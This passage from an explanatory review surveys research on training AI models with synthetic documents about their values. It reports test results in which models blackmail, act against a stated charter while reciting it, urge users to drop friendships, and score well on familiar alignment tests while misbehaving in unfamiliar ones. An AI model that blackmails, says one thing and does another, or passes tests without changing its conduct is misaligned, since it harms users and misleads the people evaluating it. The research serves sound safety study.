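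The correlation isn't enough to support that conclusion. The models were trained on different amounts of text, from under 100 million to over 300 million tokens in the larger experiments, and more text could improve recall and conduct separately. A better test would compare models that were trained on the same documents but differed in how well they recalled them. Reinforcement learning came closer to this test because it changed the models after they had been trained on the documents. It improved their factual recall but not their open-ended alignment scores, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why.

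The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think. Extra training on good answers about values didn't remove the difference, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may have learned a good deal about Claude without fully applying it to itself. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 did more harm in the scenarios when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

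In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Google DeepMind researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing traits they wanted it to have. Early versions listed the right principles when asked for important values, but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Later versions did better, after the team improved the documents and added example conversations.

Baines and colleagues invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to ships' crews. They trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter, which favours crews that have had less work and never mentions cost. They then finetuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 8,192 decisions in which the crew favoured by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter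 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the finetuning with 164 of those decisions, or 2%, replaced by ones that chose the cheaper crew against the charter's rules. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet it recited the charter as well as before and said it preferred rules to profit about as often, so questions alone would not have revealed the difference between the two models. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a Gemma model often reasoned about the charter in writing, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew.

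### Beliefs that did not reach behaviour

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found a similar gap with beliefs about the world. After finetuning on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis, models expressed different attitudes when asked directly about these subjects, but not when asked loosely related questions. Their behaviour on practical tasks did not change. Finetuning models on liberal or conservative conversations, by contrast, also affected their results on a later task that measured gender bias. The study concludes that preferences stated in conversation carry over to actions more readily than beliefs taught as facts through documents.

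This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's results and those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models mostly used implanted facts in related tasks. The two kinds of training in the ICML comparison differed in subject as well as format, so it can't isolate the effect of format. But several other experiments suggest reasons for the disagreement beyond this flaw.

One difference is whom the documents are about. A text on factory farming teaches a model about farms, while Anthropic's documents described Claude itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Compassion in Machine Learning*, trained models on documents that linked concern for animals to the AI assistant, and the models became much better at recognising and giving weight to animal welfare. The ICML study included a similar subject and had a quite different outcome, but it also used different tests.

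Whether a model acts on such descriptions also depends on the training that follows. For *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Hahm, Jin and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents about each of three invented characters. One of them, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping human friends. After training on the documents, two models showed almost no sign of either habit. The researchers then finetuned them on answers that demonstrated only the rubber-duck style, and the models began urging users to let their friendships fade. Models given the same finetuning without the documents never did this. Across the three characters, the undemonstrated habit appeared in 23% to 93% of test answers. When the researchers instead taught one of the models a different style of explanation or a different interest, the undemonstrated habit appeared in at most 10%.

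Training on documents can therefore change how a model responds to later training without changing its present behaviour. A test run straight after the document training would miss this change, which may partly explain the result of the ICML study. Hahm and colleagues also brought out the hidden habit with a prompt that asked for the demonstrated one, so lengthy finetuning wasn't needed.

They then added documents about a second character, who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky. Finetuning on the rubber-duck style alone now led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of answers, although no document mentioned both the style and whisky. Models that can't combine two new facts to answer a question can evidently still link two behaviours through a third. This is a risk for developers as well as an opportunity, because harmless finetuning could bring out unwanted behaviour described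 in documents that look unrelated.

The details of the training recipe also affect whether a model uses what it was taught. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) taught models which behaviours authorities reward. At first the models stated the new belief in answer to direct questions but often didn't use it in tasks. To make the models use it more readily, the researchers dropped the opening tags and ordinary web text that Slocum and colleagues had used to keep implanted claims out of unrelated conversations. The tags and web text may also have kept some beliefs out of tasks where they were relevant.

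Later training can also erase the effect of such documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared two copies of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that choose the right action and the other on documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. The two copies differed on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. After training on mathematics and coding, they scored about the same on agent tests, and no better than a copy trained on neither set. On some conversational tests, both kinds of document improved behaviour, perhaps because both drew attention to alignment. OpenAI's setup differed from Anthropic's, in which the documents described the model's own character and reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's documents were about AIs in general, and the later training included no demonstrations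 of good conduct.

The experiments suggest that documents work best when they describe the assistant itself and later examples agree with them. Such examples may not be necessary, since Anthropic's documents reduced blackmail after only ordinary chat training. Contradictory examples do much more damage than having none. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the demonstrations for Qwen2.5 with ones that contradicted its spec, the rate of harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents it rose from 44% to 65%, so midtraining still helped, but it didn't make the model resistant to contradictory examples. Jose and Stastny found documents even less useful against an association the model already held.

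Midtraining is meant to teach rules that the documents describe but no demonstration covers, and these are the hardest case. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five clauses of their charter and left out two. On those two, GLM-4.5-Air complied 19% of the time without training on the documents and 53% with it, while a smaller Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. In a second setting, they taught models an imaginary version of Python. Finetuning on some of its rules made most of the models less likely to follow the others. A company could use documents to explain its deletion policy, but this evidence suggests it should also demonstrate every rule at least a few times and check its other training data for examples that break the rules.

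### What the scenario tests can miss

Most of the favourable evidence comes from a handful of scenarios, and Anthropic designed or supported much of the work. Good scores on such scenarios can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on situations that resembled the test, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The results from the advice data are better evidence of a general change, because that data looks nothing like the tests and also produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment. After reporting substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, however, Anthropic found worrying behaviour in a wider range of simulated workplaces.

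Baines and colleagues independently checked the main figures for model spec midtraining, but on the same scenarios. Their own experiments used invented settings, mostly with one training run each. They copied public methods and expect leading developers to have better ones. At Google DeepMind, training on documents improved results on most of four safety tests, and training on example conversations improved results on all four. The team spent many weeks without success, partly because the training damaged the model's other abilities. A model that can no longer use a tool can appear to be refusing to misuse it, so safety tests need to be paired with tests of ability.

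Reinforcement learning can also produce broad improvement. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good conduct in realistic situations and reported gains on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training. Nobody has compared this approach with training on documents on the same model.

Most of the scenarios also tempt an agent to protect itself or to reach its goal by an obviously unethical act. An agent that deletes the table "cr_07" during a routine clean-up faces no such temptation and may not notice that it has a choice. Few of these tests measure whether a better character would help an agent notice such a choice.
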